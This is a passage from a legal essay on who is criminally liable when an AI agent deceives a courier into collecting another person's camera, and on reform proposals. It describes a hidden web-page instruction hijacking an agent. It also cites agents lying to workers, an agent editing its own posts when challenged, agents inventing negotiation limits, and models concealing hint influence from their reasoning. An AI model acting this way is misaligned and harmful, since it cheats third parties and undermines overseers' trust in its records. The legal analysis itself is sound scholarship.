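In the camera case, the user's later messages may therefore be more revealing than the original request. "Get me a good camera by tonight" is much more ambiguous than "Can the studio trace the courier?", typed at seven o'clock. But a user in variant B who has just found a stranger's name in the bag might panic and ask the same question.

### When nobody can identify the user

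A user can hide behind a shell company or a service that masks their internet address. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that they may also use an openly available model that requires no account, so there may be no provider for the police to approach. Without logs, nobody can tell whether the AI agent followed its user's instructions or departed from them, which also makes it hard to prove a case against the developer.

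The courier may then be the only suspect the authorities can reach, but the prosecution must still prove the courier's own guilt. The user's absence can even weaken that case. If the courier is charged with money laundering, an English court can infer from the circumstances that the property came from crime, but under *R v Anwoir* (2008) the inference must be irresistible. A courier who suspected something could therefore go free because nobody can establish whether variant A or variant B took place.

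The problem for an honest courier is preserving evidence of what they read. The AI agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests edited its earlier posts when someone challenged them, so a post may have changed since the courier read it. A screenshot of the original helps, but the platform's edit history is better evidence.

The camera may be the best lead for the police, because somebody has to receive it at six o'clock, and that person may be the user. A scheme that only collects information, such as notes on when someone leaves home, has no such handover.

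### When outside text may have hijacked the AI agent

Suppose a thief hides an instruction on a camera-hire website for any AI agent that reads the page to have the photographer's camera collected and sent to the thief's address. An innocent user's AI agent visits the page, follows the instruction and deceives the courier. The request for a camera and the payment for the errand both came from the user's account, and only the delivery address points to someone else. Only the thief has a guilty mind, and a prosecutor could argue that the thief stole the camera through the hijacked software and the courier.

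Mehta and Deshkumar note that such instructions could also be in a worker's profile or in the results a worker sends back. A guilty user could falsely claim that the agent was hijacked. Once there is some evidence for that claim, the prosecution must make the jury sure that it is false.

In 2003 a London jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. He raised a similar defence, saying that someone else had controlled his computer with a malicious program, although investigators found no trace of one.

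A complete tool log would make the claim easier to test. If the AI agent was already planning to take the photographer's camera before it opened the suspicious page, the page did not give it the idea. The log has to include the page's text, not just its address, because the thief can remove the instruction an hour later.

Investigators could also repeat the task with and without the page. They would need many runs, because the same prompt can produce different plans. This may not be possible if the developer has withdrawn the model by then. If the AI agent sent a courier for the photographer's camera in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 3 of 100 without it, the page would be the likely cause. That would be strong evidence for the defence, unless the user had planted the page.

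### The AI agent's written reasoning

Many AI models write out reasoning before they act, as GPT-4 did before it lied to the TaskRabbit worker, and this reasoning can look like a confession to a jury. If the AI agent in the camera case wrote "the user wants this camera even though it belongs to someone else", a prosecutor would want to show the jury that sentence.

But it would be the model's guess about the user, and the user may never have seen it. The text may not explain the model's own behaviour either. In experiments published since 2025, researchers have put hints in questions and found that models often changed their answers to match the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A court therefore cannot rule out hijacking just because the AI agent's reasoning doesn't mention the hidden text.

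The AI agent's written reasoning is more useful when other records confirm it. If the reasoning contains the photographer's name and the tool log shows that the agent had just read that name on the studio's website, the prosecution can prove that the software had the information, but not that the user had it.

### Mapping responsibility with "operational agency"

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes organising this evidence around three characteristics of an AI system, which serve as clues to the fault of the people behind it. The system's goal-directedness stands in for intention, its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for the care that people took. The paper calls this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the software to those people, instead of making the software a legal person.

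The accompanying graph has a point for each human, organisation and AI agent, joined by arrows that show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label describing the interaction and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, that shows how much the interaction matters for liability.

In the worked example, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and the agent launches other AI agents that copy protected material. The developer bears heavy responsibility because, on the assumed facts, it rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, the software logged warnings about infringement, and the only safeguard was a blocklist that was easy to evade. The user bears light responsibility for an ordinary request, but heavy responsibility if they told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

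A graph of the camera errand would have these arrows:

| Arrow | Label | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer → AI agent | Design and safeguards | Depends on earlier tests and warnings | The same |
| User → AI agent | Instruction | Heavy | Light |
| AI agent → courier | False story and £40 | Passes on the influence of others | The same |
| Courier → receptionist | Story repeated in good faith | Light | Light |

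The two variants differ only in the user's instruction. The AI agent pursues a camera with the same persistence and tells the same lie in both, so its goal-directed behaviour cannot show which kind of user it had. This is a serious objection to using that behaviour as a proxy for the user's intention.

Mukherjee and Chang look for a system's goals mainly in its design, such as what its training rewarded. This approach works better against a developer who built software for one illegal purpose than in a case involving a general-purpose AI agent, which will pursue almost any goal a user gives it. They accept that a broad goal with foreseeable harmful effects may point only to recklessness or negligence, neither of which is enough for theft.

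They also rely on innocent agency, calling AI the "quintessential" innocent agent and citing section 2(b) and the Model Penal Code. Section 2(b) fits reasonably well, but the Code refers to an innocent *person*. The camera errand also has a human innocent agent, the courier, who would be assessed under the graph like any other individual, on what they knew and did.

The framework suits civil law better than criminal law. All five of its real-world case studies are civil disputes, ranging from a robotaxi accident to rent-setting software. A civil court can divide responsibility between a developer and a user, but a criminal jury must be sure of each defendant's guilt, and it cannot use a "moderate" arrow to decide whether to convict. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a developer as knowing about risks that its own software had flagged. An English court following *Rose* would be reluctant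 to do that in a manslaughter case if nobody had read the warnings.

The graph still helps investigators decide which records to request. Mukherjee and Chang observe that if software launches other AI agents without telling the user, the design keeps the user ignorant. An investigator in the camera case should therefore find out what appeared on the user's screen. If the app showed the user the false message meant for the courier and the user pressed "approve", that would be much better evidence of intention than anything the AI agent did, though the defence could reply that people often approve things without reading them.

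## Proposals for closing the gap

Complete records would help convict the user in variant A, but in variant B they would only confirm that the user is innocent. If somebody should be criminally responsible for what happened to the photographer's camera in variant B, the law has to change. Some reformers would start by changing how the law treats the AI agent.

### Prosecuting the AI agent

Hallevy proposed two models besides the one that treats an AI system as an innocent agent. Under natural-probable-consequence liability, programmers or users who planned no offence are liable for one they should have foreseen. This is a form of negligence, so it would not make anyone guilty of theft in variant B. Under direct liability, the AI system is itself the offender. Hallevy argues that a court should be able to convict a system that meets every requirement of an offence, including the fault element.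 Courts already convict companies, which also have no minds of their own.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take this idea seriously but reject it. Their opening example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms, learns to look beyond Amazon, and orders Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call such cases "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine has in effect committed the crime and no identifiable person is culpable, and Variant B fits that description.

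The case for punishing an AI system is that a conviction would publicly condemn the wrong and might deter others. If a court can switch off or reprogram a valuable system, its owner has a reason to prevent offences. Abbott and Sarch think the law could convict an AI system without contradicting itself. It could attribute a human's guilty mind to the system, as American law attributes an employee's to a company, or it could use strict liability or analyse the system's own information and aims. But they expect conceptual confusion and "rights creep", where an entity that can stand trial starts to acquire rights as well. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

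The comparison with companies also has limits. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders. Those people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced, but an AI agent may have nobody in that position.

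*The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises the practical difficulty of identifying what exactly a court would punish. If the court banned only the copy of the software that hired the courier, the user could open a new chat and repeat the errand. Banning the whole model would also shut down every copy that had done nothing wrong. One response the paper discusses is to group a user's AI agents into an "A-corp", a legal entity that has its own money and can sign contracts. A court could then fine the entity into bankruptcy, however often the software had copied itself. But the money would ultimately be the user's, so the fine would fall on someone the court had not found guilty.

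If Parliament made AI agents capable of theft anyway, innocent agency would fit variant B, with the AI agent as perpetrator and the courier as its innocent agent. The court would still need to find something equivalent to dishonesty and to an intention to keep the camera from its owner. The AI agent's failure to arrange a return would be evidence of that intention. No human would be punished, but a large company that used the AI agent might be affected. The offence of failing to prevent fraud requires a *person* associated with the company to have committed fraud, and the AI agent, which lied to get the camera, could now be that person.

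The change could also make variant A harder to prosecute. The best argument that the AI agent's choices do not break the chain of causation is that it has no criminal volition. If the law recognised such volition, the user who ordered the theft could claim to be at most an accessory to a theft the AI agent committed freely. If the AI agent had chosen to take another tenant's camera, the user could rely on the case of Archer, whose advice led to a poisoning he had not agreed to. A statute could rule out these defences, but only if it did so expressly.

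### Attributing the AI agent's conduct to people

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also reject legal personhood for AI, but they want courts to give legal weight to what AI agents do. They separate an entity's legal status from attribution, meaning who bears the consequences of its conduct. They argue that a court can decide whether to treat software's conduct as intentional in a particular area of law, and attribute it to the people behind it, without deciding whether the software has a mind.

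Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for attribution: how far the system chose its own means, whether it persisted towards a goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. In the camera errand, the AI agent chose to use a courier and carried on when the hire shops were closed, which favours attribution. The courier relied on the agent's message, but Gervais and Nay are mainly concerned with systems designed to inspire trust. The setting counts for less, since fetching a camera is less risky than giving medical advice or talking to children.

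Gervais and Nay support the approach with two experiments. In 50 trials, AI agents met repeated failures but never drifted from their goal, even when they gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations, AI agents invented budget limits and costs. Gervais and Nay infer that anyone who gives an AI agent a broad mandate should expect some deception. This inference goes slightly beyond the evidence, because bluffing about a budget is a common bargaining tactic, unlike lying about who owns a camera. Another AI agent, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering.

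One objection is that attribution amounts to personhood. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution leaves responsibility with humans and works differently in each area of law. Facts that make someone liable in tort do not automatically establish the fault element of a crime. The reply is convincing, but it also means their approach would not make the user in variant B a thief and would, at most, strengthen the photographer's civil claim.

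Proposals for criminal law include prosecuting people who recklessly deploy AI agents and treating a refusal to run available tests as possible evidence of wilful blindness. Another is to create new endangerment offences, which would punish someone for knowingly creating an unjustifiable risk. The Model Penal Code already has such an offence, but it is limited to danger of death or serious injury. An offence modelled on it could cover an AI agent that sends strangers up unsafe ladders, but would not cover the loss of a camera.

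In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, it would instead require the people who design, maintain or use the program to behave reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for threats understood that the statements were threatening, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speakers. This reasoning does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and does not fear prosecution.

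The argument works well for Ayres and Balkin's own examples, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. It is much weaker for theft, because a human would go to prison, so liberty is at stake again. They also say that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. But if the user in variant B had sent a human assistant for a camera and the assistant had stolen one, the user would not have been a thief either. Replacing the assistant with software does not reduce the user's duty under the law of theft, but it does remove the only person a court could have convicted.

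A narrower version would keep a defence for people who took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin cite a US Senate bill of December 2023 that would have imposed strict liability for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A similar offence for AI agents that obtain property by deception could apply to the user in variant B, or to the business that supplied the software. The prosecution would not have to prove dishonesty, so Parliament should call the offence something other than theft.

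### Deterrence instead of blame

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue that the search for someone to blame has failed. Extending criminal liability to innocent users would undermine the principle that people deserve punishment only for their own fault, while civil remedies may be too weak to prevent the harm from recurring. They therefore propose a separate system of sanctions aimed at the AI agent's decisions and would leave the criminal law for humans unchanged.

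Nerantzi and Sartor's main example is market manipulation. Navinder Sarao, whose trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, used a program to carry out his own strategy, so the authorities could trace the wrongdoing back to him. A newer AI trader might receive only the goal of making a profit and work out for itself that misleading other traders is profitable. If no human intended or could reasonably foresee this, Nerantzi and Sartor call it a hard AI crime. The AI trader cannot feel guilt, but it can compare gains and losses, so a penalty that it counts as a loss may change what it does.

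Under the economic theory of crime, on which they rely, a penalty *S* makes an offence unprofitable only if it is greater than *G* divided by *p*, where *G* is the gain from the offence and *p* is the chance of being penalised. Suppose that taking the photographer's camera saves a hire fee of £150 and that the AI agent estimates a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed £1,500 to make the taking unprofitable. If the AI agent could reduce that chance to one in a hundred by concealing what it did, the penalty would have to exceed £15,000, so a financial penalty alone would also reward concealment.

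A more basic difficulty is that the theory fits software that maximises a measurable quantity such as profit. An AI agent built on a language model has no explicit measure of gain from which a fine could be subtracted, and its behaviour depends largely on training and instructions. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that only AI agents with certain features can be deterred. For others, somebody would have to build the expected penalty into the software. Researchers on a related project at the Max Planck Institute draw that conclusion and treat only humans as eligible for punishment, when they fail to include a compliance mechanism or delegate carelessly.

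In variant B, this approach might lead a suitably designed AI agent to wait for the hire shops to open. If the agent took the camera anyway, nobody would be convicted of theft, but a developer that had left out a compulsory mechanism might face a separate charge.

### Strict liability for users and couriers

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for users where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. It compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under the Animals Act 1971. Because a keeper can be liable for harm even after taking every precaution, the same rule is attractive for people who deploy AI agents and benefit from them.

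The paper's comparison treats strict liability for a dangerous species as depending on the keeper's knowledge, but under the Animals Act 1971 knowledge matters only for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. The Act also creates civil rather than criminal liability. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a better criminal precedent, because an owner can be guilty under it if a dog is dangerously out of control, even if the owner did not expect it.

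If the new rule required the user to know that an AI agent was dangerous, the first-time user in variant B would probably still be innocent. Without that requirement, the user would be guilty for using a popular product to get a camera by that night. Nerantzi and Sartor consider such liability acceptable in civil law but hard to justify in criminal law. A small fine for failing to supervise an AI agent would be easier to defend than a theft conviction, though it would be a weaker deterrent.

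The same paper suggests making it an offence to get round a model's safeguards. The offence could catch some users who intend a crime, but also researchers who test those safeguards for good reasons. It would make no difference in variant B, where the user typed an ordinary request.

The paper's introduction and conclusion propose strict liability for recruited people too. Its detailed discussion supports liability based on knowledge, along with a possible duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. This milder version is much fairer. Strict liability would convict the courier in variant B, who earned £40, believed a plausible message and knew less than anyone else involved except perhaps the receptionist. It would also do little to deter the scheme, because the AI agent could hire someone else the next day.

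Couriers can check only what is visible. This weakens the argument, which a supporter might make, that couriers are the last people who can stop a physical crime and that strict liability would make them check. A duty to ask the receptionist whose camera it is would be reasonable if the bag had a stranger's name on it. The duty would make less sense for every parcel, and a courier who asked and received a mistaken answer would need a defence.

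*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for developers when harm to society is large-scale, by analogy with chemical pollution. This would not cover a case involving one camera. The paper also draws on systems intentionality, an Australian idea that a company's policies and procedures can reveal its state of mind. This could help if a company set up its purchasing software to get equipment by any means and ignored repeated complaints. In variant B, however, a weak testing programme would suggest carelessness about AI agents in general, and a court would still need evidence of dishonesty.

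### Platform checks and identifiers

A hiring platform can make the errand harder without deciding who is guilty. The simple wording rules that researchers tested on RentAHuman's postings would not flag the camera errand, but a platform could require a release code before a courier collects anything valuable, which the holder of the item would ask its owner to confirm. In variant B, the photographer would know nothing about a collection, so the receptionist would refuse and the errand would end as it does in variant D. The AI agent could try to trick the photographer into confirming the code, but the photographer knows best whose camera it is.

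Under an economic test of negligence, a platform is careless to omit such a check if the burden of the check, *B*, is less than the probability of a loss, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. If one collection in 2,000 resulted in the loss of a £3,000 camera, the expected loss would be £1.50 per collection, so a check costing 50p would be worthwhile. However, nobody has published the real probability.

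Disclosure to the *user* could have a greater effect on criminal liability. If the law required an AI agent to show the user its message to the courier before sending it, an honest user could stop the errand, and a dishonest user's approval would be evidence against them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* doubts that humans can review the hundreds of steps an AI agent may take, and warns that supervisors come to trust the software too much. The requirement would therefore work better if it applied only when an AI agent first hires or pays someone.

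Identifiers would tie an AI agent's actions to a human or organisation. The paper describes a system in which a platform admits an AI agent only if it identifies itself and its owner. This would help most when the user is unknown, because the police would have somebody to question besides the courier. Criminals could still use stolen identities or models that they run themselves, though platforms that turned away unregistered AI agents would make those methods harder to use. A universal register would also record the errands of law-abiding people. Identifiers would add little in variant B, since the user is already known and an identifier cannot establish intent.

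### AI agents that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose placing legal duties on AI agents and requiring people to design the agents to comply. An AI agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights or full personhood. Most legal duties belong to beings that also have rights, but they argue that an entity can have one without the other. They answer the objection that AI is only a tool by imagining a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

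The fault element is again a problem, because it is unclear whether software can have a guilty mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer something like knowledge from the information given to the AI agent, and something like intention from its instructions and written reasoning. They also suggest that designers can take a simpler approach and build agents that avoid the prohibited act. For example, an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property complies with a law against doing so, whatever its state of mind.

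On that approach, variant B could end before the courier leaves home. The AI agent's files showed that the camera belonged to a photographer, so it could see that its message was false without a theory of innocent agency. It would have had to hire a camera lawfully or tell the user that it could not get one in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models not to act illegally, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works. An AI agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise, as the model in the UK institute's tests may have done, could break the law while trying to follow it. The proposed solution for high-stakes settings is to test AI agents before deployment and refuse permission to deploy those that fail.

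O'Keefe and colleagues offer four sample duties for people, which would have different effects in variant B.

| Sample duty | Likely effect in variant B |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to develop a law-following AI agent | The developer is liable if it neglected reasonable tests for this kind of deception |
| Do not knowingly possess an AI agent that is not law-following | The user is not liable, having no reason to know |
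| Do not deploy an AI agent that is not law-following (strict liability) | The business that supplied it may be liable without fault |
| Do not knowingly use an AI agent that is not law-following | The user is not liable the first time, but might be after earlier incidents |

One lie would not necessarily prove that an AI agent fails the standard, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following AI agents to break the law occasionally. Most of the penalties they discuss are civil. They are most confident about requiring tests for AI agents in government, where legal immunities can make later lawsuits ineffective, and much less sure what to require of private companies.

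### Changing the words "another person"

A smaller reform would be to amend the statutes on innocent agency. The Australian Parliament could, for example, add "or of an AI system" after "conduct of another person" in section 11.3 of the Criminal Code. The section would then cover a theft by a delivery robot, and a court could more easily treat an AI agent's false email as the user's own conduct.

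The amendment would not change the outcome in variant B, because the existing wording already covers the courier and the user would still have no intention to steal. If the amendment instead allowed software to be the *procurer*, the AI agent would become the perpetrator, and an AI agent is difficult to try and punish.

Careless drafting could do harm. If a legislature added wording on AI to some provisions but not others, defence lawyers might argue that it thought the others did not cover AI systems. Under a safer clause, a person who uses an AI system to bring about conduct would be treated as if they had used any other tool, and the fault element of the offence would still apply. In England, Parliament could include such a clause if it ever enacted the Law Commission's draft statute.

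Utah has already passed a similar law. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause generative AI to commit it. The second ground suits variant A well. A prosecutor in variant B might rely on "otherwise cause", but a court is unlikely to read two words in a general provision as removing the fault element from theft.

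### What governments have done

The main recent federal step in the United States is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to further other crimes during such a break-in. The order names the existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and expressly mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully, but it creates no new offence. It also does not make variant B a priority, because nobody in that case broke into a computer.

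The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

States have gone further in some respects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. One such risk is that an AI model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. That is close to a legal definition of variant B, except that the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another California law from the same year, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. It would help a photographer who sued for compensation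 in California, but it doesn't change criminal law. Idaho and Utah have gone in the opposite direction from Hallevy by passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

The European Union's AI Act works mainly through safety duties and administrative fines. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The courier would then know that the client was software, but not that the camera belonged to a stranger. The Act also prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but a single false message about a camera would be hard to fit under that rule. Gervais and Nay note that the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on civil liability for AI.

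Australia's federal Criminal Code already lets a court find a company at fault because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. This is a useful starting point for cases against businesses that run AI agents, but an employee, agent or officer must normally have carried out the conduct, and software is none of these. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied largely on existing laws.

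In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales considered gaps in liability and the possibility of legal personality for AI, but did not propose reforms. Parliament has already taken a different approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of offences arising from how an authorised vehicle drives itself. A company must accept responsibility for the vehicle's safety in advance, and it commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need.

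A similar scheme for AI agents would give the photographer in variant B an identifiable company to complain about. The company would face sanctions for unsafe software, or prosecution if it had misled the regulator, but it would not be guilty of stealing the camera.
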